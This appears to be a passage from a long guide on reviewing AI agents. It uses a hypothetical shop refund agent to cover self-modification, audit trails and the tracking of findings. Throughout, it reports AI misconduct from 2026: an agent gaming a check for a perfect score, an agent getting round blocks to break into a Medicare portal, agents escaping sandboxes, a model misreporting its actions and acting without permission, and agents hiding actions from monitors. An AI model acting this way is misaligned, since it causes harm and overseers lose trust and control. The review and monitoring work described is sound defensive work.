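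Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in an isolated sandbox with a strict time limit. Each agent could change only its own Python code, not the underlying model, the archive or the method of choosing parents. The archive recorded which change had produced each agent, so the researchers could trace any behaviour back to its origin. They found no evidence of malicious behaviour, but in a separate experiment one agent earned a perfect score by interfering with the check instead of fixing the problem.

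### What followed in 2026

Later systems have made more of the agent editable. The original system used a fixed, human-written procedure to generate the request for each improvement. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) let the agent rewrite that procedure as well. The new system's coding gains were similar to the original's, but it also improved at other kinds of work. Its score for predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper rose from 0 to 0.71. The first agent scored 0 because it got the answer format wrong, so part of this gain came from learning the format.

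The most interesting result for a reviewer is that the system developed persistent memory and ways to track its own performance. Someone who had approved it as an agent without memory would have approved a quite different system. However, the researchers kept the evaluation fixed, and in the main experiments the agent couldn't change how the system chose parents. They don't claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

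Another successor, Live-SWE-agent, changes its own tools while working on a problem, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). This makes review harder because there is no natural pause between when the agent makes a tool and when it uses it. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) ran its tests in containers with no network access and read-only access to the host computer's files. The paper calls for a new review before anyone uses the system outside that setting.

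A contaminated self-modifying agent may be difficult to repair. Roesner and Kohno (2026) found in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that contamination often persists even when the agent keeps improving itself with clean material. Restoring a version from before the contamination therefore seems safer than hoping the agent will correct itself.

These experiments don't show that companies are letting business agents rewrite their own code. Claude Code's memory is a much smaller step.

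### Whether to allow it

The case for self-modification is that an agent that can't learn will repeat its mistakes. Anthropic advises people to add an instruction when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, and auto memory saves them some of that work. If the refund agent notices that one courier marks lost parcels as delivered, a note will help it with later claims involving that courier. If the agent has no memory, staff have to spot the pattern and update the instructions. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that agents could improve their own safeguards if the evaluation rewarded it.

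The case against letting an agent modify itself after approval is that the approval covers only the system that was reviewed. After the agent has made 50 edits to its skills, the inventory of its actions may be wrong, and so may every calculation based on it. Nobody has decided to accept the new risk if it hasn't been noticed.

The argument against self-modification is decisive for permissions, checks and any code that enforces a limit, because reviewers can't predict what will restrain an agent that can change these. The argument is much weaker for memory. Reviewers can approve the agent together with any notes it might write, provided that the enforced limits hold whatever the notes contain. They can test this by loading the worst notes they can think of and seeing what the agent manages to do. Instructions and skills fall in between, and letting the agent propose changes for a person to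 review seems a reasonable compromise.

Enforced limits won't catch every bad note. The refund agent might record that customers from a certain town are usually dishonest and start refusing their claims without exceeding any limit. Somebody should read the notes regularly, and the weekly sample of refunds should include refused claims.

### Changes that reopen a review

OpenAI recommends reassessing an agent when it gains new tools, data access, autonomy or execution environments that could change its impact. For the refund agent, this could mean:

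| Change | Example | What to review again |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | A connector update lets the agent issue store credit | How much credit it could issue before somebody stopped it |
| New data access | The agent can read old chat conversations | Who can write in them, and what the agent could disclose |
| More autonomy | Staff stop approving the emails it writes | What it can now complete without another decision |
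| New execution environment | The shop moves the agent to another server | Which files, credentials and addresses it can reach, and whether the stop control still works |

A new model version should be on the list too. Zhang and colleagues took the best agent their system had produced on SWE-bench and ran it with different models. It solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks with the original model, 59.5 per cent with a newer one from the same company, and 33.0 per cent with one from another company. These figures measure skill rather than safety, but they show that changing only the model can greatly change an agent's behaviour.

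An agent should also be reviewed when its task widens, even if its access doesn't change. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, without counting success in one class as evidence that it will succeed in another. The shop would learn little about how well the agent arranges replacements from a year of correct refunds.

### The cost of reviewing frequent updates

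A full review after every update would take too much time. Suppose the refund agent depends on six outside components, each updated twice a month, and a full review takes two working days. Reviewing all 12 updates would take 24 working days, more than most months have. The shop would soon stop reviewing or stop updating, and without updates, known security holes would stay open. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want components kept up to date but also want tools restricted to approved versions, so the shop can't drop either reviews or updates.

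To reduce the work, a program can compare the actions a connector offers before and after an update, including the information each action accepts. If nothing has changed, the program runs the tests that closed the earlier findings, such as submitting a refund on an expired order. If they pass, the update goes live without a meeting. If the update adds an action, OpenAI recommends blocking that action until its owner has reviewed it. With that action blocked, the shop can install an urgent security fix the same day and consider the new action later.

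A person would review only the questions that the change affects. If the change added an action for issuing store credit, the reviewer would recalculate the possible losses but would not necessarily revisit the rules for subagents.

This approach will miss some changes. An update can alter what an action does without changing its name or the information it accepts, and the tests cover only failures someone has thought of. Small updates can also add up to a different system, even if none would justify a review alone. The shop should therefore still do a full review at fixed intervals, perhaps once a year, and after any change of model.

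### The refund agent's settings file

The payment service enforces the $500 ceiling on refunds, but the shop sets the amount. The shop keeps it in a settings file on its server, and a program copies it to the payment service every night. The refund agent's notes are in the same folder as that file, and the agent can write to everything there.

Using the agent's account, the reviewer raises the refund ceiling from $500 to $501. The next morning, the payment service accepts a test refund of $501. The agent's narrower token does not prevent this, because the nightly program uses its own credential. If a manipulated agent raised the ceiling to $5,000, it could make 350 refunds in 35 minutes, worth up to $1.75 million. The $6,000 daily cap would prevent most of that loss, but the shop had planned to store the cap in the same file as the ceiling.

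The review's seventh finding is that the refund agent can edit the file that sets its own refund ceiling. The shop moves the ceiling and the daily cap to a folder that another account owns, and a manager must approve any change to them. Before the nightly program copies the figures, it compares the file with the approved version. If the two differ, it stops and alerts the manager. The agent keeps its notes, but each must include the number of the ticket it came from.

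To close the finding, a tester uses the agent's account to try to lower the ceiling to $499, and the operating system must block the change. The tester also tries to delete the file and put a new one in its place, because on many systems an account that can write to a folder can replace a file it can't edit. Next, an administrator changes the figure without approval, and the nightly program must not copy it. A change the manager has approved must go through. Finally, the tester adds a false note saying that a supervisor has waived the return period and starts a new session. The payment must still fail if the order has expired.

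## Audit trails

Each note the refund agent saves now includes a ticket number, so staff can trace a false rule to the ticket it came from. They also need to be able to trace the agent's payments and emails. An audit trail is a protected record that connects an effect to the action that produced it, and to the agent, task and principal behind that action. It should let someone who wasn't there work out which agent did what, under whose authority, and what changed.

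Engineers can rarely find out what an agent did by running it again on the same input, although this often works with ordinary software. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that an agent may act differently on an identical prompt, because the model's output is partly random and the agent's surroundings change. A rerun therefore can't replace a record made at the time of the action.

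### Debugging logs, self-reports and reasoning

Most software already keeps a debugging log. A typical entry might record that a refund request succeeded in 340 milliseconds, which lets an engineer rule out a network problem but doesn't identify the order or the person who authorised the work. Developers also reword these entries, switch them off and delete them after a few days, which is fine for debugging but not for an investigation.

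Asking an agent what it did is a poor way to establish what happened. The PocketOS agent's "confession" was generated after the deletion, from the preceding conversation. A different model given the same conversation could have written much the same confession without having deleted anything. A fluent admission of guilt probably seems more credible than a denial, but neither is evidence of what happened. Railway's own record of the request, the token and the volume would be better evidence.

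An agent may also misreport its actions in its own favour. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent might do this to avoid being shut down, and they recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs. Self-reports are still useful for identifying what to investigate. If the refund agent reports three refunds but the payment service shows five, someone should find out why.

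Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because it may have influenced the action. It might show whether the refund agent misread a date or believed a story about a supervisor, which no payment record could reveal. But the written reasoning can omit something that influenced the action. When researchers put hints in test questions, models often used a hint without mentioning it. Some suppliers also show customers only a summary of the reasoning.

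In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, was less monitorable, meaning that people or programs reading it are less likely to notice misbehaviour. An audit trail that relies on reasoning text could therefore lose much of its value when an organisation changes models, even if the logging stays the same. Reviewers can accept this text as evidence of why an agent may have acted, but they need other evidence of what it did and what it had permission to do.

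### What a record should contain

OpenAI lists six items that organisations should collect at a minimum. The table applies them to a single refund. The poor record names only a service account (an account for programs rather than people) that several of the shop's programs share.

| Item | Complete record | Poor record |
|---|---|---|
| Principal, agent and task | Customer service manager, under the refund authorisation of September 1; refund agent, configuration 14; ticket 20418 | shop-backend |
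| Context and policy | References to the ticket and to order 77302; return-period rule, version 3 | Nothing |
| Action and destination | Refund of $180 to the card that paid for order 77302 | Refund, $180 |
| Approvals and enforcement decisions | No individual approval required; return-period check passed; day's total $2,340 of $6,000 | Nothing |
| Result and effect | Request accepted at 14:02:11 UTC; money sent at 14:14:11 UTC | Success, 14:02 |
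| Link to other security records | Task number 20418-3, also in the order, payment and email records | Nothing |

The principal is the manager who authorized the payment by approving this kind of refund in advance, not the customer whose ticket started the task. The complete record shows that nobody looked at this particular refund before it went out.

The poor record is also misleading about the result. At 14:02 the payment service had only accepted the request, and staff could have cancelled it for another 12 minutes. An investigator needs to know both the result of an action and its material effect, which OpenAI lists together.

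Misuse can go unnoticed even when the log names the right agent. In the procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, the intruder works through a trusted agent, so the logs look legitimate, which delays detection. Recording the task as well makes this kind of misuse easier to notice, because a reviewer can see that an agent working on a ticket about order 77302 issued a refund on order 90115.

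No single system holds all six items, so someone has to be able to join records from several systems. OpenAI expects the gateway that checks access requests to show what the agent attempted and with what authority. Monitoring software on the machine shows the agent's state, and the harness can help explain the purpose and which credentials the agent used.

### What reviewers test

Reviewers first check whether the audit trail is complete. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that tools may operate outside monitored areas, so an agent can cause effects that never reach its log. A simple test is to compare the trail with another system's records. If the payment service shows 96 refunds for Tuesday and the audit trail shows 94, two refunds took an unrecorded route. The agencies also recommend a unified log of all exchanges between agents. For subagents, the trail should include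 the grant chain.

Every token, request and message in a task should include the same identifier. Without it, investigators have to match records by time and amount, and two $40 refunds in the same minute look identical. The harness should attach the identifier, because if the agent could choose it, a manipulated agent could label a payment with somebody else's ticket.

The agent must not have write access to log storage. The agencies recommend isolating agents to prevent this access and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. In their example, a patching agent deleted the firewall logs because an insider asked it to.

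Engineers can also make tampering visible by including a hash of the previous record in each new one. If someone alters or removes a record, the hashes after it no longer match. An intruder who controls the whole store could recalculate them all, so the organization should regularly copy the latest hash to a separate system. Even then, the hashes reveal only changes made after a record was written, so they can't expose a record that was false from the start.

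Reviewers should ask what happens when the log is unavailable. If the agent keeps working, anyone who can crash the log can act without leaving a trace. If it stops, a fault in the log also stops refunds. For payments and emails, stopping seems the better choice, since a customer can usually wait an hour for a refund. An agent that handles emergencies might need a small temporary log of its own so that it can keep working.

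All the systems should take their time from the same source and record it in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Otherwise, the records can show events in the wrong order. For example, if the server where staff approve emails runs three minutes fast, an email sent one minute after approval will appear to have been sent two minutes before it. An investigator would conclude that the agent had bypassed the approval gate.

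The trail should also include actions that a service refused. OpenAI wants responders to be able to distinguish a blocked unsafe attempt from an unauthorised effect that went through. Refusals also give early warning of faults. If the payment service has rejected 40 refunds on expired orders in one morning, the limit is working but something is wrong with the agent or its tickets.

### Tracing an effect backwards

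The best overall test starts with something that really happened and works back to the person who authorised it. For the refund agent, the reviewer could proceed like this:

1. Pick a refund from the payment service's records.
2. Find the request that caused it and the token that came with the request.
3. Identify the agent or subagent that held the token, and the configuration it was running.
4. Find the task and read the ticket that started it.
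5. Find who authorised that kind of task, and confirm with them that they did.

A reviewer who starts from the audit trail will find only the actions it contains, while tracing back from the payment service may reveal a refund with no ticket behind it. Someone who didn't build the system should do the tracing, because its builders can fill gaps from memory without noticing.

A few successful traces don't prove that the trail is complete. If 5 per cent of refunds were untraceable, a random sample of 10 would contain none of them about 60 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 10). The reviewer would need a sample of 59 to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Counting records is a better way to find missing ones, but tracing is useful for checking whether existing records are usable. The sample should include an old refund and an email as well as recent payments.

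### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The case is a useful test of detection because both sides had records of it.

The fullest account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on November 23. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then made the portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

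| Date in eastern Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency finds the email in a daily check of its inbox for public tip-offs | 84 |
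| September 15 | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

Other accounts differ by a day. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the breach to June 18, and Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery to August 11. The breach happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19 in Canberra, when it was still June 18 in San Francisco. Time zones may also explain the August difference.

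The agency didn't discover the breach itself. At a parliamentary hearing on October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that it "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had promised an investigation into why government systems missed the breach. The government released that review's recommendations on November 10 but not its findings, so the public still doesn't know why.

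ANAO, Australia's national audit office, had earlier rated the agency's arrangements for managing cyber security incidents as partly effective. That rating is consistent with what happened, but it doesn't explain why nobody noticed this intrusion.

There were probably warning signs. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports Albanese as saying that blocks had been stopping the agent before it found a way around them. Software can look for a series of refusals followed by a success, provided that somebody records the refusals and sets an alert.

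OpenAI's records were good enough to reveal the breach, but the company found it only when it reviewed billions of agent runs after the Hugging Face incident. It then took another four weeks to tell the agency. Better logging wouldn't have shortened that delay, because the company chose to wait. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it now thinks it better to inform people even with partial information.

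Once Services Australia knew where to look, its staff searched its own logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI had described. This is the right way to treat a company's report about its own agent. On September 18, while the search was still going on, a briefing told the minister that there was no evidence of access to personal information. The lack of evidence is reassuring only if the logs would have shown such access.

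OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and an alarm sounds if they use the internet in an unintended way. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said this had let the company tell the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. This is much faster than 83 days, though it is one case and the company's own account.

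Australia may soon set a reporting deadline by law. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including that it "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations themselves create no duty and set no start date.

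### Volume, privacy and unread records

People who run agents object that a complete audit trail produces more data than anyone can use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners concede that long reasoning chains produce very large logs, much of which is repetitive or irrelevant. Information Age reports that OpenAI's search for misbehaviour covers about 50 petabytes, uses around 7,000 dedicated processors and costs more than $500,000 a day.

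Few organisations have that problem. If the refund agent handles 100 tickets a day and each produces 10 action records of 2 kilobytes, the shop will store only about 0.7 gigabytes a year. Full transcripts of everything the model read and wrote take up far more space, so the shop can store them separately and delete them sooner.

Privacy is the more serious objection. A trail that copies every ticket becomes a second database of customers' complaints, addresses and perhaps illnesses, and more people may have access to it than to the original tickets. The guidance conflicts on this point. The agencies recommend monitoring prompts, memory and internal reasoning as well as actions, whereas OpenAI advises keeping references and details of decisions but minimising private content.

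OpenAI's approach seems better for the permanent record, but someone may edit or delete the ticket that a reference points to. Storing a hash of the ticket's text lets an investigator tell whether the ticket has changed, without storing what the customer wrote. Transcripts are still worth keeping for a few months, with access limited to investigators, because some failures, such as a false promise in an email, are impossible to understand without the text.

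Often nobody reads the records. Investigators can still use them after an incident, but unread records don't help anyone notice a problem as it happens. Reading everything isn't realistic, so the shop should have software raise an alert for a few conditions, such as a burst of refusals, a payment with no task number, or an hour with no records. The agencies recommend giving priority to cases where a guardrail was triggered or a person refused an action. A tester can check the alerts by causing one of these conditions on a test order, without warning, and timing how long somebody takes to respond.

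Organisations may also use an agent to read the logs, as OpenAI suggests. That agent will read text from strangers, including any instructions a customer hid in a ticket, so it should have read-only access to the logs and no other access.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Three articles of the EU AI Act deal with logs, and all three apply only to high-risk systems. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, and they must support monitoring by its maker and its user. Article 19 requires the maker to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on the organisation using the system. Other laws, particularly on data protection,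 can change the period. All three articles have the same postponed start dates as the Act's stop requirement, December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

A system could meet these requirements and still have a poor audit trail. For most systems, the Act lets the maker decide what each record contains. It specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the period of each use and the people who verified the results. None of the three articles expressly requires a record to name the principal or prohibits an agent from writing to its own logs.

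Six months may also be too short. The Straits Times reports that in October 2026 OpenAI was reviewing agent tests going back to November 2025, which it could not have done if it had deleted all records older than six months. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January and came to light in September. An organisation that fully reviews its agents once a year could reasonably keep the short records of actions for at least a year.

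### The refund agent's records

The reviewer picks a $180 refund from three weeks ago and tries to trace it. The payment service's record lists only shop-backend, the service account that all the shop's tokens belong to, so the refund could have come from the agent or from an employee using the shop's order page. The harness keeps its own log, but it deletes entries after 14 days and stores them in a folder the agent can write to.

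The review's eighth finding is that the shop can't connect a refund to the agent, the ticket and the person who authorised the task. To fix this, the harness attaches a task number to every token, request and email. The payment service stores the number in the unique reference that already prevents duplicate refunds. The harness and the payment service send their records, including refusals, to a separate store that accepts new entries but no changes, and the shop keeps them for a year. Each morning a program compares the previous day's refunds with these records and alerts a manager to any difference.

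To close the finding, a tester who didn't build the system picks 10 refunds and 5 emails, at least one of which involved a subagent, and traces each to the person who authorised the task. The tester then uses the agent's account to try to alter one record and delete another, and both attempts must fail. A refund request on an expired test order must appear in the trail as refused. The tester also uses the agent's token to pay a small refund on a test order without a task number, and the next morning's comparison must show it as a discrepancy.

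## Recording findings and tracking them to resolution

The review of the refund agent has produced eight findings. The shop has made some of the fixes, such as the narrower token, but has only planned others, such as the daily cap. Reviewers keep a register of findings so that nobody mistakes a planned fix for a finished one. A finding stays open until someone shows that the gap is gone or a named person agrees to run the agent with the gap for a stated period.

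### The parts of a finding

Written out in full, the finding about the refund agent's token looks like this:

| Part | Entry for finding 4 |
|---|---|
| Condition observed | The refund agent's token can change the shop's payout account |
| Evidence | On September 22 the reviewer used the token to submit the account the shop already had, and the payment service accepted the request. The register holds the request, the response and the configuration number |
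| Criterion | A credential permits only the operations that the agent's task requires |
| Consequence | Anyone who copies the token could redirect the shop's income with one request |
| Severity | Critical |
| Owner | The payments engineer |
| Due date | September 29 |
| Closing test | The new token can refund a test order but fails to change the payout account for lack of permission. The payment service rejects the old token, and no other credential within the agent's reach can change the account |

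Separating the condition from the consequence helps when people disagree about a finding. The payments engineer may doubt that anyone would steal the token, but can't dispute that the payment service accepted the request. The criterion shows that the finding is more than the reviewer's preference, and the evidence lets someone else repeat the test.

A finding's owner has to be someone who can make the change. OpenAI says a threat model should name accountable owners for consequential effects, and Jarmak says organisations should assign responsibility only where control exists. The customer service manager depends on the refund agent more than anyone but can't change a token's permissions, so as owner they could only keep reminding the engineer to do it.

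It is best to write the closing test before anyone designs the fix, because people tend to write tests that their own fix will pass. The test should cover the harmful effect as well as the route the reviewer happened to find. When OpenAI withdrew its agents' shared credential before the Hugging Face attack, a test of that credential would have passed, even though the agents could still leave each other messages.

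### Severity and what it blocks

Reviewers rate a finding by how much harm the enforced limits still allow, whether anyone could undo it, and whether anyone could stop it in time. Suppose the shop decides it can tolerate losing $6,000 in a day. It rates a finding critical if a failure could cost more than that or disclose a customer's record, and nobody could undo the harm or stop it in time. It rates the finding high if people could undo or stop most of that harm. All other findings are medium.

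Likelihood isn't part of the rating, but it can help the shop decide which critical finding to fix first.

| No. | Gap | Worst case when found | Severity | Blocked until closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only a written instruction enforces the return period | $175,000 in 35 minutes | Critical | Automatic refunds |
| 2 | Nothing limits total refunds | $175,000 in 35 minutes | Critical | Automatic refunds |
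| 3 | The agent sends emails without a gate | One email discloses a customer's record | Critical | Emails the agent writes itself |
| 5 | Subagents inherit full authority and keep it | $875,000 in 35 minutes | Critical | Starting subagents |
| 6 | The shop can't revoke the agent's authority or cancel accepted refunds | $360,000 after somebody has shut the agent down | Critical | Automatic refunds |
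| 7 | The agent can edit its own refund ceiling | $1.75 million in 35 minutes | Critical | Automatic refunds |
| 8 | Nobody can trace a refund to its ticket and authoriser | No direct loss, but slower investigations | Medium | Nothing |

Including the token, seven of the eight findings are critical. That many critical ratings is reasonable because the shop had no limit on total refunds and no complete way to stop them, which meant almost any other gap could become very expensive.

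A critical finding blocks the access it concerns, but the agent may still do other work. The refund agent, for example, could sort tickets and prepare refunds for a person to issue during the repairs. If the agent already has the blocked access, the shop suspends that access. A high finding also blocks access unless someone with enough authority accepts the risk, while a medium finding can stay open until its due date.

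Findings can depend on one another. The daily cap would reduce the worst case for finding 1 to $6,000 a day, but the shop had planned to keep the cap in a file that the agent could edit. The reviewer should lower the severity rating of finding 1 only after a tester has confirmed that the cap works and that the agent cannot edit the file. The rating would still be high, because wrong refunds could continue until they were found in the weekly sample.

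### From open to closed

For the token, the finding goes through five states:

1. Open: the reviewer has recorded the gap, and the payments engineer has a date for fixing it.
2. Fix proposed: the engineer suggests a token that can only issue refunds and read the related payments, and the reviewer agrees that it would meet the criterion.
3. Fix in place: the agent uses the new token, and the engineer has withdrawn the old one.
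4. Verified: someone other than the engineer runs the closing test on the live system and saves the results.
5. Closed: the reviewer confirms that the test covered the version now running and that no part of the finding remains.

If the closing test fails, the finding goes back to open. The engineer can't move it past "fix in place" on their own. Jarmak applies the same rule to work done by agents. An agent's report can mark an attempt as ready for checking, but the work counts as complete only when there is independent evidence. Her reason is that in one set of trials, a model submitted work every time, but an outside check found that it had solved the task in only 44 per cent of them.

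A fix can exist for months before it protects users. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it created a vulnerability, but had not released a new version at the time. Anyone still running the old version should have kept the flaw at "fix proposed" in their register.

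An organisation may decide to leave a finding unfixed for a while. A risk acceptance records who made that decision, why, what limits apply in the meantime, and when the acceptance expires. Whoever accepts the risk needs authority over what the organisation could lose, so an engineer who is late with a repair shouldn't accept the risk created by the delay.

The shop might do this with finding 8, since the new storage for records takes a month to build. Its director accepts the finding until October 30, on condition that the harness keeps its existing log for 90 days in a folder the agent can't write to. On October 31 the finding reopens as overdue unless the director makes a new decision. The reviewer should also look at all current acceptances together, because their combined risk may be too high even if each is tolerable alone.

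### Where the practice comes from

NASA has long used two kinds of form to record problems at design reviews, although usage varies between its centres. Reviewers typically use a review item discrepancy to report a conflict between the design, or its documents, and a requirement. They use a request for action to ask the project to do something, such as another analysis, even if nobody can point to a broken requirement. For example, a reviewer who suspects, but can't yet prove, that customers could learn which stories the refund agent believes could use a request for action to ask the shop to test the agent with 50 invented stories.

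NASA's *Systems Engineering Processes and Requirements* connects these forms to the schedule. Before a critical design review, a project must have resolved the items from earlier reviews or have a timely plan for closing those still open. This makes old findings harder to forget, although a project can still proceed with unresolved problems if it has such a plan.

US federal agencies record security weaknesses in a plan of action and milestones, a format the White House budget office set out in a 2001 memorandum, M-02-01. Each entry includes the money or staff needed for the repair, which a simple list of findings often omits. A due date for building the refund agent's record store means little if nobody has set aside an engineer's time for the work.

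The memorandum also tells agencies not to change the original completion date. They record delays separately, so a reader can see how often the date has slipped. An agency may mark a weakness as completed only after it has fully resolved the weakness and tested the correction.

NIST's *Risk Management Framework* (2018) makes one senior official responsible for deciding whether a federal system may operate. That official can't delegate the decision to accept the system's risks, and the permission to operate can have an end date. The shop doesn't need a federal process for one agent, but it can easily copy the practices of keeping the original date fixed, testing that work is complete and having a single person accept risk.

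### Stated and demonstrated controls

A control may be documented, or even coded, without working. AgentStripes, a scale from Naik and colleagues that rates how well engineers have built an agent, is meant to distinguish these cases. It rates 40 capabilities, such as keeping runs within limits, controlling consequential actions and protecting secrets, from 0 to 3. It

separately grades the strength of the evidence for each, from E1 for documentation to E5b for independent testing.

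The ratings produce a score weighted by severity, and every 12.5 points can earn one level, which the paper calls a stripe. Three gates, called basics, safety and demonstration, also set minimum requirements for the levels. An agent with 60 points would have enough for four stripes, but it would stay at two unless its safety behaviour, including its stop control, had been shown in actual runs.

When Naik and colleagues applied the scale to the code and documentation of 30 public Python agents, 17 received one stripe and one received two. They could not determine a level for the other 12 because the language models that judged the evidence did not have the necessary files. The results depended on the thresholds for each level rather than the scoring weights.

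When the AgentStripes judges looked at the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when Naik and colleagues changed which evidence the judges saw. The judges came from one family of models, so their agreement shows consistency but doesn't prove that the levels were right. Most of the paper's contributors work for Algen.AI, and they revised the rules after seeing the first results. AgentStripes is too new to use as a pass mark, but its results are a good reason to record what a reviewer saw and to write "undetermined" when the necessary evidence is missing.

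A design review can use the same distinction without the scoring. The refund agent's daily cap is a stated control while it exists only in a plan or settings file, and becomes a demonstrated control once a tester submits refunds and the payment service rejects the one that would push the day's total over $6,000.

### How two AI companies paused and restarted work

After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work and later resumed most of it. Their public posts serve as a partial register. Several of the pauses involved reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives.

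| Paused work | Published condition or repair | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's outside cyber evaluations | Partners follow new practices for isolation, scope and live monitoring | Resumed by August 31 |
| Anthropic's higher-risk RL environments | Manual review for some, an updated classifier for others | Most RL had resumed by August 31, but some environments had not |
| OpenAI's RL on models intended for deployment | Hardened environments and wider monitoring | Resumed after two weeks |
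| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | Validated safeguards and more evidence of alignment | Restarted on August 28 |
| OpenAI's most capable models, in September | Repaired weaknesses and better monitoring and shutdown systems | Resumed on October 1, after 11 days |

Some of these conditions are easier to check than others. Whether somebody has manually reviewed a training environment is a yes-or-no question. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) didn't specify a score or test that would count as enough evidence of alignment for the company's largest run. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* gives the run's restart date, which was ten days after the company had described it as on hold. An outsider can't tell from the published condition whether the run met it.

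Anthropic had already used a clearer process in April, when it froze changes to its production RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system around them. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments, including broken tasks and tasks where a model could earn a reward by cheating. Every repaired environment then needed a new certification before a training run could use it.

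Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers to security and safeguards. It says it set strict exit criteria for each team and that most teams had met them by early summer. It did not publish the criteria, so readers cannot check how strict they were.

OpenAI had paused internal access to another model, built for long tasks, before it announced the August pause. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model failed in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI built new tests from those failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. A real failure is a good basis for the test that closes a finding, though the repaired system may still fail in a new way.

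Test results can also prevent a release, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra in September. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

### Who checked the companies' fixes

Both companies tested new safeguards against past incidents. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face activity through its expanded monitoring. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

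A replay is weaker evidence than a new case, because the engineers knew what the system had to catch. The September incident was a better test of the monitoring. The isolation that should have kept a model in training offline failed, and the model reached the live internet. Monitoring flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

Anthropic reported that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour from its incidents, but monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the most worrying case. The model had written that its environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. This finding can't be closed yet, and Anthropic says it is working on making these monitors more robust.

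These were the companies' own tests. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a September 2 letter to Anthropic that outsiders could not evaluate the company's assurances about its production safeguards while it withheld the logs. He also asked whether it could confirm that the three incidents it had disclosed were the only ones. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth.

METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and gives METR wide access to transcripts and employees. Anthropic found the transcripts of the fourth incident while assembling material for METR.

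OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal monitoring from July 21 to August 11. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the patches. In the refund agent's register, those findings would be at the "fix in place" stage.

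In the review, METR and Redwood also estimated that only 75 to 94 per cent of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, as CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reported. A description of the monitoring system would not have revealed that figure. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. The outside estimate describes the system as it was in July, so it neither contradicts nor confirms that claim.

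Independence involves more than working for a different organisation. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions. The evaluators had unusually deep access, but readers still depend partly on OpenAI for information about the results.

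A colleague who did not build the fix is independent enough for most of the findings about the refund agent. If every engineer reports to the manager who set the launch date, the shop should probably hire an outsider for the critical findings.

### Safety cases

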